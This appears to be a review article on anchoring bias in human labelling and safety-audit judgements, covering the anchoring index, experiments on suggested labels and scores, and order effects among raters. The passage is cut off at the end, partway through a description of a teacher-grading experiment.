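# Anchoring and insufficient adjustment in human labelling and safety audit judgements

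## What anchoring is and how its size is measured

Anchoring is the tendency of a person's judgement to land close to a number they saw or considered beforehand. Suppose a rater is scoring a chatbot's answers from 1 to 5 and sees that an earlier reviewer gave one of them a 4. She would have given that answer a 3 on her own, but after seeing the 4, which is the anchor, she gives it a 3.5. The anchoring effect is the shift in her score towards the anchor compared with the score she would have given without it, which here is half a point.

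Anchors are common in labelling and safety audits. Annotators accept or correct labels that software proposes, and auditors open files that already contain last year's figure. But the methods for measuring anchoring, and most of the evidence about it, come from psychology experiments whose participants often guessed at trivia.

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports the best-known anchoring experiment. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants first judged whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations' members, and then gave their own estimate of the share. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 in the group whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

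People can also supply their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and its median answer was 2,250. The other saw the same numbers in ascending order, and its median was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. In five seconds a student can multiply only the first few numbers, and that partial result served as the anchor. Tversky and Kahneman explained both experiments as insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. Other psychologists have proposed rival explanations, but researchers can measure the size of an anchoring effect without choosing among them.

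### The anchoring index

A gap of 20 percentage points between two groups is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart their anchors were. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, set out a method for putting the two on one scale, and the usual measure from that work is the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

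For the wheel this gives (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 0.36, so the median estimates differed by a little over a third of the distance between the anchors. An index of 0 means both groups gave the same median answer, so the anchors made no difference. An index of 1 means the median estimates were as far apart as the anchors, which happens if everyone repeats the number on the wheel.

The index has a blind spot: it cannot show which of the two anchors did the pulling. Imagine a third group that estimated the African share without seeing any wheel. If its median had been 25, then the 10 had no effect and the 65 did all the work. If its median had been 45, the reverse would be true. A separate index for each anchor settles the matter, but it needs that third group as a baseline:

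index for one anchor = (median with the anchor − median without any anchor) ÷ (anchor − median without any anchor)

With an imagined baseline of 35, the low anchor would score 0.40 and the high one 0.33.

Jacowitz and Kahneman measured the baseline as part of their method. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which recreates classic experiments with AI agents as participants, describes the original study. Of 156 students at Berkeley, 53 formed a calibration group and estimated 15 uncertain quantities with no anchor. The researchers then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for the other 103 students. This made the anchors about equally extreme relative to unanchored estimates, so the researchers could pool questions about quite different things. They also found an anchoring-like bias when students judged whether the true value was higher or lower than the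 anchor, before giving their own estimates.

Researchers who lack a baseline have to substitute another figure. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers' Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* used an official prevalence figure in place of the control group's median, because respondents in a pilot survey found it too hard to estimate how common the diseases were without a hint. This is risky because people who have seen no anchor can still be badly wrong about a quantity, and a formula that starts from the official figure counts that error as anchoring.

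An experiment on television ratings resembles the case of the rater who sees "4 out of 5". In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) had 206 people watch the same episode of a situation comedy and rate it from 1 to 5. Before rating it, some were told that a recommender system (software that predicts what people will like) had predicted they would give it 4.5. Others were told 1.5. Both numbers were invented. The average rating was 3.48 after the high number, 2.78 after the low one and 3.22 in a control group that saw no number. Using means instead of medians, the index is 0.70 ÷ 3, or 0.23. That is lower than for the wheel, perhaps because the viewers could draw on their own impressions of the episode. The effect was the same whether they saw the number before or after the episode, as long as they saw it before rating.

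Adomavicius and colleagues found that only the low anchor moved ratings significantly away from the control group's, and they described the effect as asymmetric. But the separate indices are similar, at 0.20 for the high anchor and 0.26 for the low one, which suggests that the asymmetry comes from the anchors' distances from the control group's average of 3.22. The low anchor, 1.5, is further from that average than the high anchor, 4.5, so a similar pull per point produces a larger shift. Their second experiment supports this. It showed each viewer a real prediction that was either unaltered or shifted up or down by 1.5 points. Relative to a control group, the inflated predictions raised ratings by 0.26 of a point and the deflated ones lowered them by 0.26. The unaltered predictions did not change the average.

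### Arbitrary and informative anchors

The number on a wheel of fortune carries no evidence about the United Nations, so any movement towards it is a mistake. But if an earlier reviewer is competent, their score of 4 is evidence that the answer deserves something near 4, and a rater who ignores it throws information away. If the rater and the reviewer are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, the best combined estimate is the midpoint of their scores. A rater who would have said 3 should then say 3.5, which is an index of 0.5. She should move less if the reviewer is careless and more if the reviewer is better informed. She makes an error if the anchor weight, the share of her final score that comes from the anchor, is larger than the anchor's accuracy justifies.

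A high index therefore doesn't prove bias when the anchor is informative. In *Fooling with facts*, Yasseri and Reher (2019) ran a month-long experiment inside a mobile game whose players predict things such as share prices and flight times. Players could unlock a hint, which gave half of them a high past value and half a low one. For a flight from Toronto to Paris, one group learned that the longest flight in a ten-day period had taken 6 hours 51 minutes, and the other that the shortest had taken 6 hours 23 minutes. Both hints were true. The average index across the questions was 0.61, compared with the 0.49 they cite for Jacowitz and Kahneman's trivia questions.

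Yasseri and Reher interpret this as excessive reliance on facts, and point out that many of the hints were no more useful than one every player already had. But they concede that uninformative anchors give the clearest proof of bias, since nobody has a reason to follow them. The flight took 7 hours 4 minutes, so players who moved towards the higher hint were moving towards the truth. Players also had a limited supply of keys to spend on hints, and people may rely more on information they have spent keys on. The 0.61 measures how far informative numbers move people, and only some unknown part of that movement is error.

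Yasseri and Reher found that wider gaps between the two hints produced wider gaps between the groups' answers, but with diminishing returns. When the hints were very far apart, players increasingly disagreed with one another, and many returned to less extreme values. An outlandish anchor can therefore cause a large shift and still have a low index, because the index divides the shift by the distance between the hints. Over short distances, the effect can be roughly proportional to the distance. In a third experiment, Adomavicius and colleagues had 61 people rate jokes and altered the predictions they saw by varying amounts, up to 1.5 points in either direction. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, the journal version of that research, reports that the effect grew linearly with the size of the alteration, though alterations that small do not test outlandish anchors.

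### Automation bias and contrast effects

When a suggested score comes from a machine, automation bias can produce the same result as anchoring. Automation bias is deference to a machine because it is a machine. It can occur without a number, as when a reviewer accepts a classifier's verdict of "safe" without reading the text, and then there is no scale on which to measure how far the verdict pulled the reviewer's judgement. The wheel experiment showed that people can anchor on a number that came from neither a machine nor a source they trust. A model's "4 out of 5" on a rater's screen can trigger both effects, and researchers can separate them by keeping the number fixed and changing what raters believe about its source.

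Adomavicius and colleagues did something close to this by telling some viewers that the system was in its early stages of development and that its prediction was tentative. Among these viewers, the gap between the high and low groups shrank from 0.70 of a point to 0.25, which was no longer statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the effect depends on how reliable people think the system is and cannot be purely numerical. A smaller gap is plausible, but each group had only about 30 people. Based on the published averages and spreads, the difference between the two gaps is about 1.3 standard errors from zero, which chance alone could easily produce.

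People defer to other people as well as to machines. On twelve of Yasseri and Reher's questions, the hint was an invented prediction attributed to a member of the game's staff ("Sally"), and these hints shifted answers more than the true facts did. The comparison is loose because the two kinds of hint came with different questions. Still, the result suggests that putting a colleague's name beside a score may strengthen its anchoring effect.

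Contrast effects push a score away from the point of comparison, whereas anchoring pulls it closer. For example, a rater who has just read a brilliant answer may give the next, ordinary one a 2 when she would otherwise have given it a 3. In the formula for a single anchor, contrast appears as a negative index. Both effects can occur in one session and partly cancel, so an average shift near zero does not prove that raters judged each item on its own.

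### How large the effect is on average

The broadest estimate comes from Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which pools 2,601 effect sizes. Of these, 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one, and their average is a Hedges' g of 0.825, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group, with a slight correction for small samples. If the answers follow a bell curve, a g of 0.825 means the average person in the high-anchor group answers higher than about 80% of the low-anchor group. The effect remained large after Schley and Weingarten corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

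This g and the anchoring index are on different scales. The first television experiment had an index of 0.23, but its standardised difference was 0.71, close to the average in the meta-analysis, because viewers' ratings did not vary much to begin with. Comparing the high-anchor and low-anchor groups also combines two shifts, one in each direction, while a working rater usually sees one anchor. The standardised shifts from the control group, roughly 0.26 and 0.47 for the television anchors, are a better guide to what a single displayed score might do.

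The average also covers very different experiments. About 94% of the variation among the results is beyond what sampling error would explain. Schley and Weingarten found smaller effects, or none, when the anchor was a random number, when it came from a different dimension (such as a length before a judgement of weight), and when it was present in the surroundings but participants hadn't been asked to consider it. Replication Index, a blog about the replicability of psychological research, discusses a study of this last kind, on auctions of 1,477 classic cars, where the anchor was the price of the previous car. The standardised effect was about 0.2, and even in this study the bidders had been paying attention to the earlier price.

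The wheel of fortune experiment, the most famous demonstration of anchoring, used a type of anchor that has little effect on average. An item number or a timer in the corner of a labeller's or auditor's screen therefore probably does little harm. Numbers that look relevant, such as suggested labels and earlier scores, are more of a concern because they belong to the types of anchor with stronger effects.

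A meta-analysis compares studies that differ in many ways at once, so it can only show which features correlate with larger or smaller effects. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tested several of these features directly in a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people. Anchors that carried less information about the answer again had smaller effects, and more extreme anchors had larger ones. Rewards for accuracy made little or no difference, although the meta-analysis had linked them to smaller effects. The experiment is stronger evidence on this point, and it agrees with what Tversky and Kahneman found when they paid their participants.

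### Individual susceptibility

Tests of how susceptible people are to anchoring are too unreliable for an employer to use in choosing between applicants. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) gathered data from 41 studies with 9,825 participants, each of whom had answered at least two anchored questions. They checked whether people who stayed close to the anchor on one question also did so on others, and found only a weak tendency, with an average correlation between questions of 0.126. By the standard formula for test length, a six-question test with that average correlation would have a reliability of about 0.46, below the common minimum of 0.7.

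In principle a longer test could make up for that, and around 17 questions would reach 0.7, but it might not measure susceptibility to anchoring. In most of the studies where scores were consistent, Röseler and colleagues found that they mainly reflected a habit of giving large or small numbers, which looks like susceptibility whenever the anchors are all high or all low. The most consistent scores, with a correlation of 0.933, came from people who had priced three hotels at once against the same anchor.

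Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, describes a different kind of test that does give stable scores. People first estimate a quantity unaided, then consider an anchor, then estimate again. The score is how far they move toward the anchor, as a fraction of the distance between it and their first estimate. Röseler and colleagues object that the first estimate is itself an anchor, so the score reflects how people weigh their own number against someone else's. The score might therefore be useful for a rater who records a blind rating, made before she sees any suggestion, and may revise it afterwards, but it is of little use for a rater who sees the suggestion first.

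None of the data sets that Röseler and colleagues found contained estimates by experts, so nobody yet knows whether professional auditors differ from one another in their anchoring more consistently than students do. The failure to measure anchoring reliably also applies only to individuals. If nearly everyone shifts by a similar amount, the shift is easy to detect in a group but can't be used to rank its members. A labelling team can still measure its own anchoring by showing high, low or no suggested scores on items chosen at random and comparing the averages.

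## Suggested labels shown to annotators

Much labelling work uses pre-annotation, in which annotators accept or correct a label that a machine or another person has proposed. This should be quicker than starting from a blank form. Most suggested labels are categories such as "unsafe" rather than numbers, so the anchoring index does not apply. Researchers instead compare how often annotators choose a label with and without seeing it suggested.

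### Where the anchor acts

A team might have a model label 10,000 chatbot answers as "safe", "borderline" or "unsafe" before annotators review them. An annotator who sees "borderline" beside an answer is likely to ask whether that label is acceptable, rather than which of the three fits best. More than one label is acceptable for a doubtful answer, so she may keep the suggested one even when another fits better.

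She then accepts the suggestion or edits it. Accepting often takes one click, while editing may mean choosing another label and writing a reason, so accepting is easier even when she disagrees with the suggestion. Habit also makes accepting more likely. According to *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), a paper on labelling errors in image datasets, annotators tend to confirm a proposed class partly because clear cases outnumber ambiguous ones, which leads them to settle into a rhythm or lose focus.

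Next the team pools the labels, usually by giving each answer to several annotators and taking the majority. This vote removes many mistakes when annotators work unaided, because they make different ones. If they have all seen the same suggestion, their judgements are biased in the same direction, so they agree more often and the vote can't correct the bias. Finally, the team treats the pooled labels as correct and uses them to train or score models. If one of those models made the suggestions, the team is scoring it against labels it helped to produce.

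### Labels with no objective answer

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment that covers every step from suggestion to scoring. They used 200 quotes from small-group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Crowdworkers read each quote and ticked whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "Not wanting to get the virus" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each quote in every condition, and a label counted as the crowd's decision if at least three of them chose it.

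A control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw labels that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had chosen for the same quotes:

- One group saw a list after the quote, headed "Suggested tags:".
- Another saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI:".
- The last group saw the suggested labels already highlighted in the answer form.

Schroeder and colleagues also repeated the plain-list version with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1 70B, and with 200 quotes from conversations in Boston. Each annotator took part in only one condition.

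The number of participants is 410 in the preprint, which is the source of the results below, and 350 in the version that Schroeder and colleagues published at the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The design called for 7,000 annotations at 20 per person, or exactly 350 people, so the higher figure may include some who did not finish their batch.

The suggestions had a large effect. The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the crowd also chose, under three definitions of the crowd's decision.

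| Annotators who had to choose the label | No suggestions shown | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. Llama's suggestions had somewhat lower uptake, with 65% of them passing the three-person threshold.

Majority voting makes the shift look larger than the change in any one annotator. Suppose each annotator, working independently, had a 45% chance of choosing a given GPT-4 label. At least three of five would then choose it about 41% of the time. If seeing the suggestion raised each person's chance to 70%, the majority would choose it about 84% of the time, a rise of 43 points from an individual shift of 25. Real labels vary in how obvious they are, so the true individual shift is probably somewhat different, but the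 majority-vote figures can't be read as individual anchor weights.

In the list versions, annotators still had to enter every label themselves. They can't have followed GPT-4's suggestions to save clicks, although agreeing may still have saved them thought. The two lists differed only in whether they mentioned AI, so comparing them tests for automation bias. Since all three formats fell between 81% and 87%, naming the source changed the result by at most six points. However, annotators who saw the unattributed list may have guessed that a machine had made it, so the comparison doesn't rule out deference to machines.

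Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 as a developer might, by treating the crowd's labels as the truth. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. Llama's score rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79.

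Individual labels varied widely around these averages. GPT-4's score went from 0.28 to 0.82 on a label for trust and rapport with community organisations, but stayed at 0.81 on "Discussion of post-pandemic future", perhaps because the crowd already agreed with the model. The changes could also mislead someone who only wanted to know what people had talked about. The control group found "Basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 quotes, which made it the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination. Annotators who saw GPT-4's list found it in 19, which tied it for second most common.

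The suggestions did not save time. Annotators averaged 54 seconds per quote without suggestions, 66 seconds with highlighted labels and 78 or 79 seconds with a list. Part of the increase may be because the assisted groups also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Assisted annotators reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but they did no better or worse on the comprehension checks.

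These results do not show that the labels got worse. When Schroeder and colleagues had 15 people label the same New York quotes before the main experiment, agreement was low to moderate, and there was no expert answer key to settle the differences. The control group's majority labels are one defensible reading of the quotes, and GPT-4's may be another. If GPT-4's labels were more accurate than a hurried crowdworker's, some of the movement towards them was an improvement. The inflated F1 is a problem either way, because a model's score should not depend on whether the annotators saw its answers first.

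Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, had earlier found the same inflation in grammatical labelling, and also showed a loss of quality. Trained students corrected the output of two parsers, programs that mark the grammatical relations between words, for 360 sentences. Each parser got about 82% of words right when scored against labels that people had made from scratch, but 88% or 89% when scored against corrected versions of its own output. Where the two versions differed, judges who did not know where the labels came from preferred the ones made from scratch in 57% to 64% of cases.

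### Labels with a known answer

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Experts had already established the correct values. Workers saw a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and judged whether the statement was correct. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves rather than using an AI, and deliberately included errors modelled on ones that language models had made with similar tables.

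With an answer key, reviewers' mistakes separate into two rates:

undercorrection = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions

overcorrection = right suggestions rejected ÷ all right suggestions

Each annotator saw ten tables, and the last seven counted towards the results. The suggestions were wrong for four of those seven and right for three, so rejecting every suggestion would have scored 57% and accepting every one 43%. The annotators averaged between 66% and 68%, not far above the score for rejecting everything.

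Beck and colleagues randomly varied three features of the task. The first was the effort needed to disagree. Half of the annotators only had to mark a suggestion as incorrect, while the other half also had to type the right value. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. This result is prominent in the paper's abstract, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, cites the experiment as evidence that people are less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so takes extra effort.

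But accuracy was no lower among annotators who had to type a value (68%) than among those who did not (66%), and a regression that also accounted for annotators' characteristics showed no difference. The typing requirement led annotators to leave more errors uncorrected, but it also reduced overcorrection. Some annotators may have doubted a correct figure but kept it because they could not find a better one to type.

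The value of that trade depends on how often the suggestions are wrong. A wary reviewer might catch 70% of wrong suggestions and mistakenly reject 30% of right ones, while a lenient reviewer catches 60% and rejects 20%. The wary reviewer is slightly more accurate (70% against 69%) when four in seven suggestions are wrong, but the lenient reviewer is more accurate (78% against 70%) when one in ten is wrong. Overall accuracy may also be the wrong target. In a safety audit, accepting a wrong verdict of "safe" can be far worse than rechecking a right one, so a requirement that discourages corrections can do harm even if overall accuracy stays the same.

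The high share of wrong suggestions also limits what the experiment can show about attitudes to AI. Some annotators had answered a six-question survey on AI and automation a week earlier. Those with less favourable views rejected more suggestions, both right and wrong, and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues describe attitudes as the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. But rejecting suggestions helps when most of them are wrong, and the sceptics' advantage might shrink or reverse if the suggestions were more accurate. Fewer than half of the annotators had taken the survey, and because attitudes can't be assigned at random, something else about the sceptics could explain their results.

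The researchers also varied the first three suggestions, making them all correct for half of the annotators and all wrong for the others. This made no meaningful difference to how annotators did on the remaining seven. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may arrive with firm beliefs about AI or may judge each table afresh. Many annotators may also have missed the early errors, and so had no reason to become suspicious.

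Half of the annotators could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished in the most accurate tenth. The bonus did not improve accuracy. This fits the earlier evidence that rewards do little to reduce anchoring on trivia questions, although a small bonus that few people can win is a weak test.

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they could not measure an anchoring effect in the strict sense. A person who misunderstands the reporting rules may accept a wrong suggested figure, but might have picked the same figure from the table unaided. Their experiment shows which conditions lead people to accept or reject suggestions, whereas Schroeder and colleagues measured how far suggestions moved the labels. No experiment here does both on a large scale.

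### Studies with milder results

In other studies, annotators rewrote most of what the machine gave them. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, a pilot study for an ICML 2026 workshop, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025) asked 18 university volunteers to label surveillance-style videos. The volunteers marked where each event began and ended, named it and flagged it as normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five videos from scratch and five that a model had already divided and labelled.

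Suggestions cut the average time per video by 23%, from 190 to 146 seconds. The volunteers accepted only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged, relabelled half, and reversed the normal or abnormal flag on 32%. Agreement between pairs of annotators rose modestly, from 0.62 to 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Annotators seem to have converged mostly on timing, since they agreed more closely on when events started and ended but used about as wide a variety of labels as before.

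Gutiérrez and colleagues conclude in their conference abstract that there was no large overall shift away from human consensus. Individual annotations matched the consensus about equally well with suggestions (0.64) and without them (0.63). However, the consensus for each video came from all six people who had labelled it, including the annotator being compared and others who had seen the suggestions. If the suggestions influenced those annotators, they would have shifted the consensus as well. The preprint, more cautiously, presents the comparison as descriptive rather than as evidence that the model had no influence.

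The other reassuring figures are also inconclusive. The variety of labels can stay the same while the labels change, since a 70–30 split between "normal" and "abnormal" is as varied as a 30–70 split. The volunteers' heavy editing shows that they did not accept suggestions passively, but they may still have based their edits on the structure the model gave them. They split, merged and relabelled many suggested segments, but none of them deleted one. With so few participants, the pilot could also have missed a moderate effect.

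Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, report a similar pattern in FrameNet annotation, which links words to the scenes they evoke, such as buying or moving. Five trained annotators fully accepted only 6.6% of the suggestions from a program called LOME, deleted 19.7% and revised about 65%. The number of different scenes per document rose from 68 when people worked alone to 81 when they edited LOME's output, so the suggestions did not narrow the range of labels. The suggestions saved only about two minutes per sentence, from an average of fifteen.

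Belcavello and colleagues conclude that annotators still used their own judgement when shown suggested labels, but some of their figures point to anchoring. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, labels that people made unaided scored 0.63 against those from LOME, the automatic labeller. Labels that people made by editing LOME's scored 0.78 against LOME's and 0.75 against the unaided ones. The edited labels were therefore much closer to LOME's than the unaided labels were, as one would expect if annotators keep part of what they see.

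Annotators also carried over some of LOME's omissions. FrameNet's guidelines require annotators to record certain participants in a scene even when the sentence leaves them implicit. LOME cannot mark implicit participants and supplied only 34% of the required elements. People working alone supplied 96%, and people editing LOME's output supplied 91%. Belcavello and colleagues consider this a minor influence, and the annotators did restore most of what was missing. However, the annotators also co-wrote the paper, so they may have taken more care than hired workers would.

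### What separates the cases

Subjective tasks should leave more room for anchoring, because an annotator can accept a suggestion without feeling that she has made a mistake. Several studies fit this expectation. Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, why can’t anyone afford a house?*, had the same people label social media comments about housing, first unaided and then with a language model's suggestions. Agreement was much higher in the second round, and the mix of labels changed significantly. The model's own labels did not shift in the same way, so a difference between the two sets of comments probably does not explain the change. Practice may account for some of the extra agreement, since the unaided round came first.

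In *The LLM Effect*, an earlier and smaller study, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four policy experts assign topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. The experts' agreement with GPT-4, corrected for chance, averaged 0.44 when they worked unaided and 0.72 when they saw its suggestions. They also worked more than twice as fast with the suggestions, unlike the crowdworkers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

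Yet the subjectivity of the task does not fully explain why the studies' results differ. Video and FrameNet labelling also require interpretation, but the effects there looked mild, while Berzak and colleagues found clear anchoring in grammatical labelling, which leaves less room for interpretation. The results probably differ partly because the studies used different measures. Schroeder, Choi and their colleagues compared how closely people's labels matched the machine's with and without its suggestions, which is the most direct test of anchoring. The studies that found milder effects mainly report how often people edited suggestions and how varied the final labels were. Where Belcavello and colleagues' figures allow the direct comparison, they also show people's labels moving towards the machine's.

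The interface also affects how readily annotators accept suggestions. Among the formats that Schroeder and colleagues tried, highlighting the labels in the answer form produced the most unanimous acceptance, with 38% of GPT-4's labels chosen by all five annotators, compared with 8% in the control group. When the question is a yes-or-no one about a single figure, as in the emissions task, annotators can answer it fully just by accepting the suggestion. Video and FrameNet tools present a suggestion with many parts that annotators can adjust one at a time, so they rarely accept all of it, and anchoring is more likely to appear in the parts they leave unchanged.

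Whether anchoring does harm may depend mostly on the quality of the suggestions. Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, tested this by giving two annotators part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on) from programs of different quality. Tags that were 96% accurate raised the weaker annotator's accuracy from 94.1% to 97.1% and left the stronger one's almost unchanged. Tags that were 82% accurate lowered the stronger annotator's accuracy from 98.1% to 95.8%. Each comparison covers only about 500 words, so the changes amount to a dozen or so tags. Fort and Sagot also noticed that the stronger annotator's mistakes were more systematic with the best program's tags than when working from scratch, and tended to repeat the program's errors.

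Berzak and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the quality of the suggested label. When a reviewer had approved a label that only one of the two parsers proposed, judges preferred the label made from scratch in 74% to 85% of cases. When both parsers had proposed the same label, a sign that it was at least plausible, judges preferred the one made from scratch in 52% to 58% of cases.

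Annotators can adjust to the quality of suggested labels if they can see it. Bernhard and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-annotation Matters* that people labelling an Alsatian dialect adapted their correction effort to how good the suggestions seemed. That may be why the FrameNet annotators rewrote so much of the output they were given, which was visibly incomplete. But Fort and Sagot's stronger annotator missed some errors in the poor tags that were so obvious that Fort and Sagot attributed the misses to lapses in concentration.

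Annotators find it even harder to catch errors that look right. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, they caught 82% of suggestions with garbled digits and about 77% of those that took a figure from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that couldn't be recognised without applying the reporting rules. They also rejected a correct figure for BlackBerry 79% of the time, because confirming it took specialist knowledge. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4 and probably make fewer errors in copying digits, so a larger share of their remaining errors may be the plausible ones that reviewers tend to accept.

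## First outputs and earlier scores as anchors for raters

A rater who starts with a blank form still has anchors. The outputs she has already scored shape her idea of what a 3 or a 5 looks like. A colleague's or a model's score may appear beside the output she is reading. If someone asks her to reconsider a rating, she starts from her first score.

### The first output in a batch

A rubric may define 4 as "good" and 5 as "excellent", but it can't specify exactly where one ends and the other begins. A rater can use the first output as a comparison. If she scores it 4 and the next one looks much the same, she will probably give that a 4 too, which is anchoring. But after twenty excellent outputs in a row, a contrast effect may lead her to score an ordinary one lower than she otherwise would.

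First outputs and earlier scores both appear as anchors in experiments on relevance rating, in which people judge how well a document answers a search query. Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, gave assessors 20 opening documents of high, medium or low relevance, then compared their ratings of the next 28. Assessors who started with highly relevant documents rated the later ones lower than those who started with poor ones. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, put the net difference at around 0.3 points on a four-point scale.

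Crowdworkers in *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments* (2016) showed a similar pattern. When they saw a long run of irrelevant documents first, they wrongly accepted many documents as relevant, as if their standard had dropped. When half of the documents were relevant, the order made no significant difference. Raters can also misjudge the first items they see. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (2022) describes a small experiment from 1988 in which assessors who saw the best documents first tended to rate them too low, perhaps because they were saving the top of the scale for something better.

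Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, studied a much shorter sequence and found an effect in the opposite direction. Assessors for the search engine Bing rated one page for a query as Bad, Good or Perfect, then rated a second page for the same query. A separate group rated the second page without seeing the first. Across 400 queries, assessors who had just labelled a page Good or Perfect were more likely than the separate group to use that label for the second page, but those who had just labelled a page Bad were less likely to choose Bad again.

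Some of that matching may have another cause. Shokouhi and colleagues grouped the results by the first page's label, and a generous assessor will tend to rate both pages highly even if neither rating affects the other. The same problem arises in Thomas and colleagues' analysis of more than 300,000 routine Bing labels on a five-point scale, because the judges differed greatly in how generous they were. Judges whose first label in a session was "perfect" were 47% more likely than usual to use "perfect" later in the session, and those who began with "bad" were 9% more likely to use "bad".

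The way the effect faded is better evidence. Thomas and colleagues found that the second label in a session was the most likely to match the first, the third was less likely, and matches fell to chance some time after the tenth. A judge's general generosity would not wear off that quickly. Bing also mixed queries and documents at random, so a run of similar pages is an unlikely explanation.

An earlier estimate can influence a later one even when the items have little in common. Mochon and Frederick (2013), in *Anchoring in sequential judgments*, studied people who estimated one quantity and then another. In this line of research, estimating a wolf's weight changes people's later estimate of a giraffe's weight if both are on the same scale. *Variations on anchoring* (Bahník, Houdek and colleagues, 2019) summarises the detailed findings. Two low estimates in a row had a stronger effect than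 one. The effect disappeared when the items were very dissimilar, but returned if people had to compare them before the second estimate. A comparison without any number had no detectable effect.

Bahník and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with 388 people and 21 usable scales. For example, participants estimated the weight of either a fox or an elephant, and then of a donkey. Estimates after the heavier animal were higher by about a quarter of a standard deviation, well below the average in the anchoring literature. The difference almost disappeared when participants first estimated both a light and a heavy animal and pictured them on a number line. This supports the idea that a first item matters most when a rater has no other reference points on the scale.

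Scoring AI outputs meets both of Mochon and Frederick's conditions. All the scores are on one scale, and answers to the same prompt are similar enough that a rater will compare them without being told to. The direction of the effect seems to depend on how many items came before and how visibly they differ from the next one. A single good answer probably raises the score of a slightly weaker one, because the rater has a 5 in mind and no obvious reason to move away from it. A long run of good answers changes what the rater expects, so an average one stands out and scores lower. The opposite effect of Bad pages in Shokouhi and colleagues' experiment fits this account, since an irrelevant page is easy to tell from a relevant one. But the account rests on comparing separate studies, none of which varied both the length of the run and the size of the difference.

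Position also matters when people compare two outputs side by side. Thomas and colleagues showed 1,000 untrained judges two versions of a search results page, identical except that one had a neon green background that made the text hard to read. The green page won 32% of the votes when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right. Among experienced judges comparing ordinary pages, the left position gave an advantage of only about 2%.

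Much of the newest work on order effects studies AI judges, language models that score or compare other models' outputs. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave four of them 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, the most consistent judge chose the same position both times, and so reversed its verdict, in 24% of pairs, while the least consistent did so in 53%. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of scoring criteria in a prompt can also shift an AI judge's scores.

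These results are a poor guide to how human raters behave. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), the order in which a man and a woman appeared in a scenario strongly affected ratings by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Changing the order had no significant effect on about 600 people in an earlier study.

### A score from someone else

Showing raters a score from another person or a model works much like pre-annotation, except that the suggestion is a number and raters can move part of the way towards it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, ran a preregistered experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 and then entered the grade they thought it deserved. A checklist marked each of the five answers correct or incorrect, so the fair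 grade was easy to work out.

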